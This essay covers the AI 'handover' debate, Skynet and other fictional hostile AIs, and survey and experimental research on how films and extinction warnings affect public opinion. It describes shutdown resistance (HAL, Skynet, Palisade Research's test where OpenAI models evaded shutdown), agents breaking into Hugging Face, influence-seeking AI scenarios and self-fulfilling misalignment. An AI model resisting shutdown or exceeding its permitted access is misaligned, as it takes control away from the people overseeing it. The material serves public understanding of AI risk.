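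On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. Torres objected that a tiny minority hopes for such a future and has far too much power over everyone else's.

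Marcus read more into the post than it contains. It is one sentence long, gives no argument and doesn't say that people should disappear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) reported that Musk still had concerns about AI safety. But Musk had used the same metaphor in 2014 for something he hoped to avoid, and in 2026 he used it for success, without mentioning what happens to people afterwards. The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, an editorial from *The Economist*, noted in July 2026 that he was enthusiastically helping to create a technology that he said would leave every human being powerless, perhaps within five years.

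By late 2026 people in the industry were arguing about a "handover", in which AI systems would make the important decisions while people went on living. In November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* answered that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a handover, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

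Rejecting a handover is easier than saying how people would keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligent AI. This is Joy's relinquishment applied to one kind of machine instead of three fields of research.

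## Skynet and the film image of a hostile AI

Many people who worry about machine rule have seen a *Terminator* film, but few have read Moravec or Bostrom. Skynet, the military AI in those films, is the usual shorthand for the danger. Many researchers dislike the comparison and insist that their argument has little to do with Hollywood, though some of them misremember the plot.

### Colossus, HAL and AM

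The machines of *R.U.R.* had bodies, but by the late 1960s writers had also imagined computers that needed none, because people had already put them in charge of something. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus becomes conscious and joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. It wants to rule humanity rather than exterminate it, but threatens annihilation if people disobey.

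HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on the crew after reading the lips of two astronauts planning to disconnect it. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. AM, in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), is a war computer that hates the species that made it. It has killed everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture them. Cinema audiences knew the idea of a dangerous computer well by 1983, when *WarGames* showed one close to launching America's missiles.

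### What Skynet does

There is very little about AI in *The Terminator* (1984), which James Cameron directed and co-wrote. The characters say the name Skynet only twice, according to the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*. The audience learns about its origin only from a short speech by Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029. He describes new defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says the system became a new order of intelligence, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, its machines hunted the survivors. By 2029 the human resistance is about to win, so Skynet sends a T-800, a metal robot covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to kill the mother of resistance leader John Connor before she conceives him. Reese doesn't mention anyone trying to switch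 Skynet off.

The attempted shutdown comes from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a reprogrammed T-800, sent by the resistance to protect the ten-year-old Connor, recounts Skynet's history. A company called Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its systems fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress passes a Skynet funding bill. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, people no longer make strategic defence decisions, and Skynet learns faster and faster. At 2.14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

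The BBC sees a contradiction between the two accounts. In 1984 Skynet extends its programming to treat everyone as an enemy, and in 1991 it acts out of self-interest. The difference would matter, because careless instructions and a selfish machine are different problems. But the accounts can be reconciled, because Reese never says what people were a threat to. If they threatened Skynet's ability to do its job, it could have resisted them without being selfish, since it couldn't defend anything without power. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The films don't reveal whether Skynet still cares about its job, so they fit either reading. Skynet doesn't express hatred in either film.

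### Cameron's dream and Cameron's warning

Cameron traces the story to a fever dream he had in a cheap guesthouse in Rome in 1981. In *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, a British Film Institute interview, he says he saw a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire, then woke up and sketched it on the hotel's stationery. One drawing showed it cut in half at the waist, dragging itself across the floor with a kitchen knife. He took the relentless killer from slasher films and from the robot gunslinger of *Westworld* (1973). He also thought nuclear war quite likely, and felt that everyone who carried on as if the threat did not exist was delusional. Ellison later complained that the film resembled his television script about soldiers from the future, and the companies behind the film settled and added a credit acknowledging his works.

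Cameron seems to have started with the robot from his dream and used the computer to explain where the robot and the fire came from. In July 2023, however, he told an interviewer, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen". This is hard to reconcile with the dream, or with his remark, quoted by the BBC, that AI was "a fantasy" when he made the film. He was certainly afraid of nuclear war, and his views on present AI largely continue that fear. In CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, he calls weaponised AI the biggest danger, because an arms race could end with computers fighting too fast for people to de-escalate. He adds that companies are teaching AI greed when they build it for profit and paranoia when they build it for defence.

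In October 2024, James Cameron sent a video message to a Washington summit on AI and robotics whose organisers want rapid progress for the sake of national security (Wolters, 2024, *James Cameron*). In August 2025 he named superintelligence, nuclear weapons and damage to the natural world as three existential threats. GamesRadar+ quotes him as hoping that people will "keep a human in the loop" of nuclear decisions, but he admits that human mistakes have already brought the world close to nuclear war, which is a fair reason not to treat a human veto as a complete safeguard.

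According to Andronic (2026), in *De ce este imposibil să impunem „bariere morale” unei Inteligențe Artificiale superioare*, Cameron's latest argument is that nobody can align a superintelligence with the human good because people have never agreed on what that good is. Disagreement about religion or politics would make it hard to write a complete moral code for a machine. It does less to explain why a machine would kill everyone, since almost all moral codes forbid that. Cameron has meanwhile joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image-generating software, and hopes that AI will halve the cost of films with elaborate effects.

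### The film and the argument

The case that Bostrom and Yudkowsky make can do without most of what people remember from the films.

| Feature | In the first two films | Does the researchers' argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Skynet wakes at a stated minute | No, but the system must be able to take its own shutdown into account |
| Malice | None; Skynet sees people as a threat | No |
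| Robot bodies | Robots hunt the survivors, but missiles do most of the killing | Not to cause a catastrophe, though a machine would need them to manage without people |
| One dated catastrophe | 29 August 1997 | No; some scenarios are sudden and others gradual |
| A resistance that can win | It is about to win in 2029 | No, and a true superintelligence would make it unlikely |

Self-awareness can mean having experiences or having accurate information about oneself. A chess program avoids checkmate without fearing it, and a system could likewise avoid shutdown without feeling anything if it can work out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. NDTV's *The Skynet Question* compares the film with a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI. OpenAI's o3 model evaded shutdown in seven of 100 runs, its Codex-mini in twelve and its o4-mini in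 one. These are small numbers from a staged experiment, and the models may just have learned in training that finishing a task earns a reward. That would still be the mechanism the researchers describe, which doesn't involve a wish to live.

AI researchers who distance their concerns from the film image of a hostile AI most often reject its malice, but Skynet isn't malicious. They may be thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine agent calls humanity a disease, or of AM, the computer that tortures the last humans in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967).

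Whether a hostile AI would need a body is a more complicated question. Skynet has none, and it kills three billion people with missiles that people had already built and connected to it. A real system might act through stolen money, hacked equipment or people it had hired or deceived. But if it killed everyone, it would also lose the workers who run the power stations and chip factories. Like Butler's machines, an AI would depend on people to keep it running until it had robots or some equivalent, and Cameron did give Skynet automated factories.

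Skynet's sudden attack on Judgment Day fits the version of the AI-risk argument in which one system improves very quickly and overtakes everyone before they notice. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described two other ways to fail. In one, AI systems pursue whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and humanity gradually loses the ability to steer towards anything else. Nobody could date this failure even afterwards, so people expecting a sudden attack might conclude that all was well. In the other, systems that seek influence become part of the economy and the armed forces, then stop cooperating during a crisis.

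The human resistance is the least realistic part of the story, but the film needs a conflict. Apart from building a time machine, Skynet does nothing especially clever during the war. If it were as far ahead of us as we are of mice, we couldn't fight a war against it. This matters to policy because people who expect a fair fight can think of a disaster as something to recover from, and may be more willing to build first and correct mistakes later. They might be right if the system were only slightly more capable than people.

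Before Skynet becomes self-aware, a government gives the machine control of its weapons because the machine has performed so well. This part of the plot deserves to be taken most seriously, and Wiener described nearly the same mistake in 1960. Keeping computers out of nuclear launch decisions would prevent this mistake and stop Skynet, but it would do much less against a system that could obtain weapons for itself.

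### Pictures, headlines and talks

Most of the evidence of how far the image has spread is testimony. The BBC reports that picture editors "routinely" illustrate articles about AI with the T-800's chrome skull. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other dangers. She tells Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to discuss AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She says people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul".

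Neither claim is backed by a count, and "every" is probably an exaggeration. In a 2024 master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horvathova analysed how a selection of British news articles presented AI as an existential risk, and what part science fiction played in this. She used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of the wording of texts and the interests behind them. This method can show how a journalist uses an image, but not what share of articles contain it. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of articles, counting those that refer to the Terminator, and comparing the figure over several years.

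Researchers also use the image, often to reject it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin showed clips from the film in a 2013 talk called "How NOT to build a Terminator". Bostrom has said that his wife teases him about "the Terminator and the robot army". Michael Wooldridge, a British computer scientist, devoted a book chapter to his complaint about "the Terminator narrative". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, enjoyed the film and was pleased that it portrayed his kind of technology as promising. He became alarmed about AI only decades later, when real systems performed better than he had expected.

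American officials were just as fond of the comparison. The National Security Agency gave the name Skynet to a programme that tracked terrorism suspects through their phone records, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2015. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that could kill and whose reasoning nobody could follow. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asking how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do. The image can support different policies, since Selva's remark suggests caution and Work's suggests keeping up with competitors.

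Headline writers referred to Skynet again in 2026. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that people began to call 22 July "Skynet Day" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the agents had no weapons and killed nobody. In September, the Greek newspaper To Pontiki's article *AI* (2026) used the plot of *Terminator 2* to introduce a warning from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. The article correctly explains that Skynet acts because it sees people as a threat, and that the researchers do not think anyone has built a Skynet.

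The political scientist Drezner offers a good explanation for this in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. People judge a new problem by the examples that come to mind most easily. History has few examples of a new technology threatening the whole species, so experts and everyone else turn to stories. On this account, the film stands in for a missing historical example, and a more apt comparison, most obviously nuclear weapons, might replace it.

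### Is a film evidence?

Yudkowsky attacked the habit in an October 2007 essay, calling it the logical fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, authors invent and select events to make a good story, so the events are not a representative sample of anything. Few people believe that a film is a prophecy, and Yudkowsky pointed out that viewers of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But they still ask whether building a clever AI "didn't lead to nuclear war" in the film, as if the war had happened in some foreign country.

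Yudkowsky also complained that stories require too much detail to be likely forecasts. An author has to choose what happens and cannot write that the hero probably carried a sword. Suppose a plot involves ten independent choices, each with an even chance of matching the real future. The chance that all ten match is 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand. In information theory, the plot contains ten bits of detail, and it would take about ten bits of evidence, each halving the remaining possibilities, to make it as likely as not. Yudkowsky put the scenario of *The Matrix* at 100 bits, as a figure of speech. Anyone who begins by asking whether that scenario will come true has already ignored almost every other possible future. The film also draws attention to who will win the war rather than to how people might choose a machine's goals.

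*The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Nadworny, Detrow and Brumfiel, 2026), an American radio discussion from September 2026, contains a clear example of the fallacy and a better way to use a film. Talking about military drones, Scott Detrow says, "friends, we saw the movie," and adds that Cameron laid out very clearly what happens when people give AI too much power, although Cameron made the story up. Geoff Brumfiel, the science correspondent, instead chooses *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him to die, because the ending shows that nobody knew what the robot was thinking. He then turns to the strange messages that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in sent one another. He uses the break-in as evidence and the film only to help listeners see why the break-in might worry them.

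People who dismiss the danger because it sounds like *The Terminator* commit the same fallacy in reverse. They too are using a story to settle a question about the world, even though a bad film can have a true premise.

### Should researchers deny the likeness?

Many people who worry about AI want to distance themselves from the film because it makes them look foolish. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people naturally found such stories ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". Wooldridge has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the film makes people worry about things they probably needn't and distracts them from the problems AI already causes. Both views could be right about different audiences.

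A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, replied under the name skluug that the denials are misleading. The post quotes speeches from both films to show that Skynet attacks because it sees a threat, not out of hatred. It adds that the film and the research share a basic argument, which is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and it may not share their goals. Because the film leaves out superintelligence, it makes the danger look smaller than researchers think it is, so the honest correction is that the real thing could be "worse than Terminator". The contributor suspects that researchers reject the comparison mainly to avoid sounding crazy, and warns that this will not work, because a speaker who denies the likeness and then describes machines killing everyone will seem confused or evasive.

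skluug is right about Skynet's motive, which journalists have also gotten wrong in print. skluug points out that a Vox article contrasting the real danger with the film wrongly said that people built Skynet to slaughter humanity. The article also took Christiano's "influence" to mean persuasion, when he had meant it to include control of the military.

skluug goes too far in suggesting that stories about rogue AI are plausible for the same reasons as the real concern. Audiences accept ghosts and time travel for the length of a film, and the popularity of a plot shows only that people enjoy it. The shared argument also says only that AI *may* become more powerful and *may* have other goals. It takes further evidence to show that either is likely.

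skluug also hopes that films could help to win support, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Ord credits political backing for asteroid surveys partly to a comet that struck Jupiter and partly to *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. The comet hit in 1994 and the films came out in 1998, but NASA had already produced a plan for a survey in 1992 at the request of Congress. The films may have made the work more popular or easier to pay for. They did not start it.

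A researcher asked about *The Terminator* can accurately say that Skynet's motive is about right, that the robot war is not, and that neither is a reason to believe or disbelieve in the danger. Flat denial seems likely to fail for the reason skluug gives. In a fictional example from the sitcom *Silicon Valley*, a programmer assures a focus group that there is "no Skynet type of situation here" and immediately loses their confidence.

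### Correcting policy for fiction

In a law article from Santa Clara University, a legal scholar argues that decades of films about computers that rebel or malfunction have encouraged audiences to see AI in a negative light. People now propose that companies pause development, that legislatures impose a moratorium, or that a new federal agency license advanced AI. The scholar warns that a pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place, and that licensing might stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive. The scholar therefore wants policymakers to account for fiction's distorting influence before they decide anything.

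The advice is sensible if it means that a vivid film should not replace an argument, but it is hard to follow if it means discounting the public's fear by some amount. A government would have to know how worried people would be without the films and how worried they ought to be. If Piper is right that the films make the danger look ridiculous, the government might even have to adjust for too little fear rather than too much. The objections to pauses and licences do not depend on films. The preference for existing arrangements also works against a pause that has not begun, because companies are currently allowed to carry on.

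Connolly's complaint in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI* has the same problem. Connolly says killer robots on screen have made the public distrust military AI, while people readily accept the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. But people don't need films to make them warier of weapons than of voice assistants. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees objected to a real Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

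Official texts sometimes draw on fiction. In *Science Fiction and AI*, Rosborough (2021) asks how far lawmakers should regulate new technologies according to the mythology around them. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics opens with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It later treats Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, invented for his short stories, as addressed to the people who design and operate robots. The laws forbid a robot to harm a human being. The idea that a few rules could keep machines safe is one of the more hopeful in science fiction, though many of Asimov's plots depend on the rules going wrong. Yet much of the resolution is about who should pay when a robot causes an accident, a practical question that would arise without the fiction.

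Anyone who discounts frightening stories about AI must also discount hopeful ones, such as those built on Asimov's laws. *Terminator 2* contains both kinds, since its hero is a machine that learns to value human life. The people who build AI also have favourite stories. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in the novels of Iain M. Banks, where benevolent machines run a civilisation and its people live in comfort. When OpenAI launched a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his AI. Fictional machines, whether kind like Banks's or hostile like Skynet, are not a reason to subsidise AI, ban it or leave it unregulated.

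Nobody knows which kind of story has more influence on policy. More people have probably seen Skynet than have read Banks, but a reader of Banks who is a founder with billions to spend may matter more than a large film audience. According to Scientific American, a growing number of AI experts now want to use fiction. If they commission hopeful stories to counter the Terminator, those stories will be no better as evidence than Cameron's, and their writers, unlike Cameron, will have set out to change what people think about AI.

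## What films and extinction warnings do to public opinion

Most people can picture a hostile machine, though hardly anyone has encountered one. In *Synthetic experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave (2017) suggested how such images might matter in politics. A synthetic experience is an impression that people take from a story and later use as if they had lived through the events. Viewers absorbed in a film tend not to question it. Months later, they may feel sure that military computers get out of control, without remembering where they got the idea.

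Daniel and Musgrave are political scientists, and their main example was the effect of Tom Clancy's thrillers on American foreign policy officials in the Reagan and Bush years. Other scholars replied in a symposium, *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). Valerie Hudson pointed out that everyone takes in many stories that contradict one another, and that psychologists still disagree about whether violent entertainment makes people violent. She also doubted that officials' admissions, or factual errors that came from novels, could prove influence. Daniel and Musgrave had already conceded that any single work probably has only a slight effect overall. They called for experiments to find out how large such effects could be.

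*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reviews studies in which people who had just read a story used its claims, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. Readers did this less when the story had a fantastic setting, so audiences may trust what they learn from a film about killer robots less than what they learn from a hospital drama.

A convincing test of whether films change opinions about AI would randomly assign people to watch either a film about a hostile machine or a similar film without one. It would ask them about real AI afterwards and again some weeks later, when the mood of the film had worn off. To show an effect, the hostile-machine film would have to shift viewers' beliefs towards what it depicts, not just make them more pessimistic in general. No published experiment seems to have done all of this with *The Terminator*, and most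 of the evidence comes from surveys.

### What people have heard, and from where

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, put eight statements about the future of AI to an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Four were meant as hopes and four as fears. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true.

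| AI might... | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| cater to us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
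| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The idea of machines overtaking us was therefore familiar and unwelcome, and about twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely. But the statement doesn't mention killing anyone, so we can't tell from the answers how many people were thinking of Skynet. The survey also covered two transhumanist hopes. Living forever was one of only two ideas in the survey that excited more people than they worried, but almost nobody liked the idea of becoming part machine.

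Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of those named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they were asked to describe, and two named *The Terminator*. This seems to give little support to the idea that films influence opinion, but it isn't good evidence against it. If synthetic experience works as Daniel and Musgrave think, people forget where their impressions came from and would not mention the film.

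In a survey by Cave and colleagues, 39 per cent of people with lower incomes and less education had heard of the idea of machines overtaking us, compared with 47 per cent of better-off respondents. The researchers had expected the first group to know the idea especially well, because tabloids use the *Terminator* robot so often.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked about films directly in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic. This person expected a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy everyone by accident while trying to optimise some product, a scenario quite unlike the film and close to Bostrom's argument. Someone at a university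 may well have come across that argument somewhere other than in films.

In spring 2020 Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, using quotas for age, education and gender. About half said AI could replace human jobs, and 19 per cent said it could take over the world. About 35 per cent called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI realistic, while 49 per cent called it unrealistic. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world.

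Nader and colleagues did report that people who found entertainment's portrayal of AI realistic had 1.3 times the odds of believing that AI could take over. In the published counts, 24 per cent of the 455 people who found it realistic believed this, against 19 per cent of the 175 who found it unrealistic, a gap small enough to be chance. The result is statistically significant apparently because of the many people who had no opinion about realism, only about 15 per cent of whom believed that AI could take over. People who found the portrayal realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which does not fit well with the view that films mainly spread fear.

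A later American survey also found enthusiasm among fans of science fiction. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 adults about uploading minds to computers and making other planets habitable, both old hopes of transhumanists. They measured how often people watched science fiction in four steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. With each step, support for developing mind uploading was 0.31 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, politics and other differences. The association was stronger for following science news, with support 0.42 points higher for each step on that scale.

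That survey didn't measure fear of AI. But many stories about uploading are grim, including an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners and servants. If viewers simply absorbed the message of such stories, frequent viewers would presumably be less keen on uploading. Perhaps they remember that the technology worked but forget how it was used. Or perhaps people who already like the idea watch more science fiction.

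### Why a correlation is not enough

This last possibility affects every survey of this kind. People who already fear AI may choose films about it, or find those films more realistic. Another factor, such as an interest in technology, could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to think about machine takeovers.

Science fiction viewers can be more likely than non-viewers to believe AI could take over, even if films have no effect on that belief. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are keen on technology. Of these, 60 per cent watch science fiction and 30 per cent believe AI could take over, whether they watch it or not. Among the other 600, 20 per cent watch it and 10 per cent hold the belief, again regardless of viewing. Then 84 of the 360 viewers (23 per cent) hold the belief, compared with 96 of the 640 non-viewers (15 per cent). That gap is bigger than the one Nader and colleagues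 found between people who thought AI on screen was realistic and people who didn't.

Researchers can adjust for people's interest in technology if they measured it, but not for causes they haven't thought of. The same problem can also hide a real effect. If films frighten people but mostly attract optimists, a survey might find no difference between viewers and everyone else.

In a study of British patients' views, *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, one participant recalled probably first getting the idea of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. Daniel and Musgrave describe this kind of influence, but this participant took from the films that AI belonged to "a fantasy world", which suggests that a film can make a danger seem unreal even as it makes it vivid.

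### A film about a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch the whole of either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy from the same year about a man who says he can travel in time. Their analysis covers 56 people, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

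Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a care robot might do. The difference was 1.00 points on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. This is good evidence that a film can give people a lasting picture of a machine they have never encountered, although scores on this measure were easy to raise. It included statements such as "I could name several chores" that a robot could do for an elderly person, and the students had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do chores for one.

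The film had no detectable effect on whether the students would want to use such a robot. The estimated increase was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. The researchers would have needed more than a thousand students to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. They instead emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the first step was tested by random assignment. The others are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and students who already liked robots may have given favourable answers throughout.

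The robot in the film is also kind, and Appel and colleagues warn that a film about dangerous technology might have the opposite effect. The closest test of frightening films is Young and Carpenter's experiment on "killer robots", which measured support for a weapons ban rather than fear of AI in general.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

The experimental evidence about warnings is better than the evidence about films. Many critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had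 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which matters because with so many tests some results will look significant by chance.

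| Effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How much present harms would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

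Both figures in the first row and the 0.18 in the second are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in a larger sample. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. So the headlines made people about a quarter of a point more worried about catastrophe and did not make them care less about anything else.

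Participants in the experiments saw the headlines once and answered immediately, so the results do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or what years of such coverage would do. The control group read nothing, so part of the change may come from reading any alarming news about AI. More importantly, a person can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so the warnings could distract institutions even if they do not distract individuals.

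There is less evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown as talk of extinction has spread. That doesn't show how much attention those harms would have had otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulation.

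A longer and more personal warning may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising objections. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

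The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges, so a few changed answers near the middle could shift it by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

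In 2023, a large survey asked AI researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The figures from the talk cover only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening on the end of the world. The study had no control group, the speaker helped to write it, and people answered soon after the talk. The result shows that an argument can sway newcomers without a film, but not that they were still worried a month later.

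Worry also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in the scenario. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the researchers work in campaigning or communications and have a professional interest in which message works, though that also gives them a reason to get the answer right.

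### What people now fear

Recent polls suggest that people are worried about AI, mostly for reasons that have little to do with machines taking over. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. Among those who rated its risks to society as high, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reported that 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presented poll results in which majorities supported slowing AI down to protect jobs.

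These worries do not seem to be fading as people get used to the technology. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American surveys from 2024 and 2025 and finds no improvement in views of AI science. The strongest concern was about unintended consequences, a term that could cover anything from a wrong diagnosis to human extinction.

Pollsters can get a much more dramatic answer by asking a different question. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for it. Reading only this poll would lead a politician to overestimate how much voters think about extinction, and reading only polls about the economy might have the opposite effect. Many people also have mixed feelings.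 Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, identifies at least six outlooks on AI, each with its own hopes and limits.

Researchers can study large collections of text to learn what reasons people give, without a pollster choosing the options. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three main disputes: whether AI's abilities are designed or emerge from scale, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. On the second question, the films clearly portray Skynet as a mind.

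Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They collected 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, then compared pairs of opposing arguments to find where each pair first diverged. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, for example how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. They seldom disagreed about present facts or about whether extinction would be bad.

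The guests are mostly experts, so this doesn't explain why the public worries. But it suggests that evidence about the speed of progress or the chance of recovering from mistakes could settle part of the dispute and help people who are trying to make up their minds.

### Stories that machines read

Developers train language models to predict text that contains far more about hostile AI than any filmgoer encounters, including plot summaries of the *Terminator* films and decades of essays by people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A model that has learned to predict that AI systems will deceive people might do the same when it plays the part of an AI system. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

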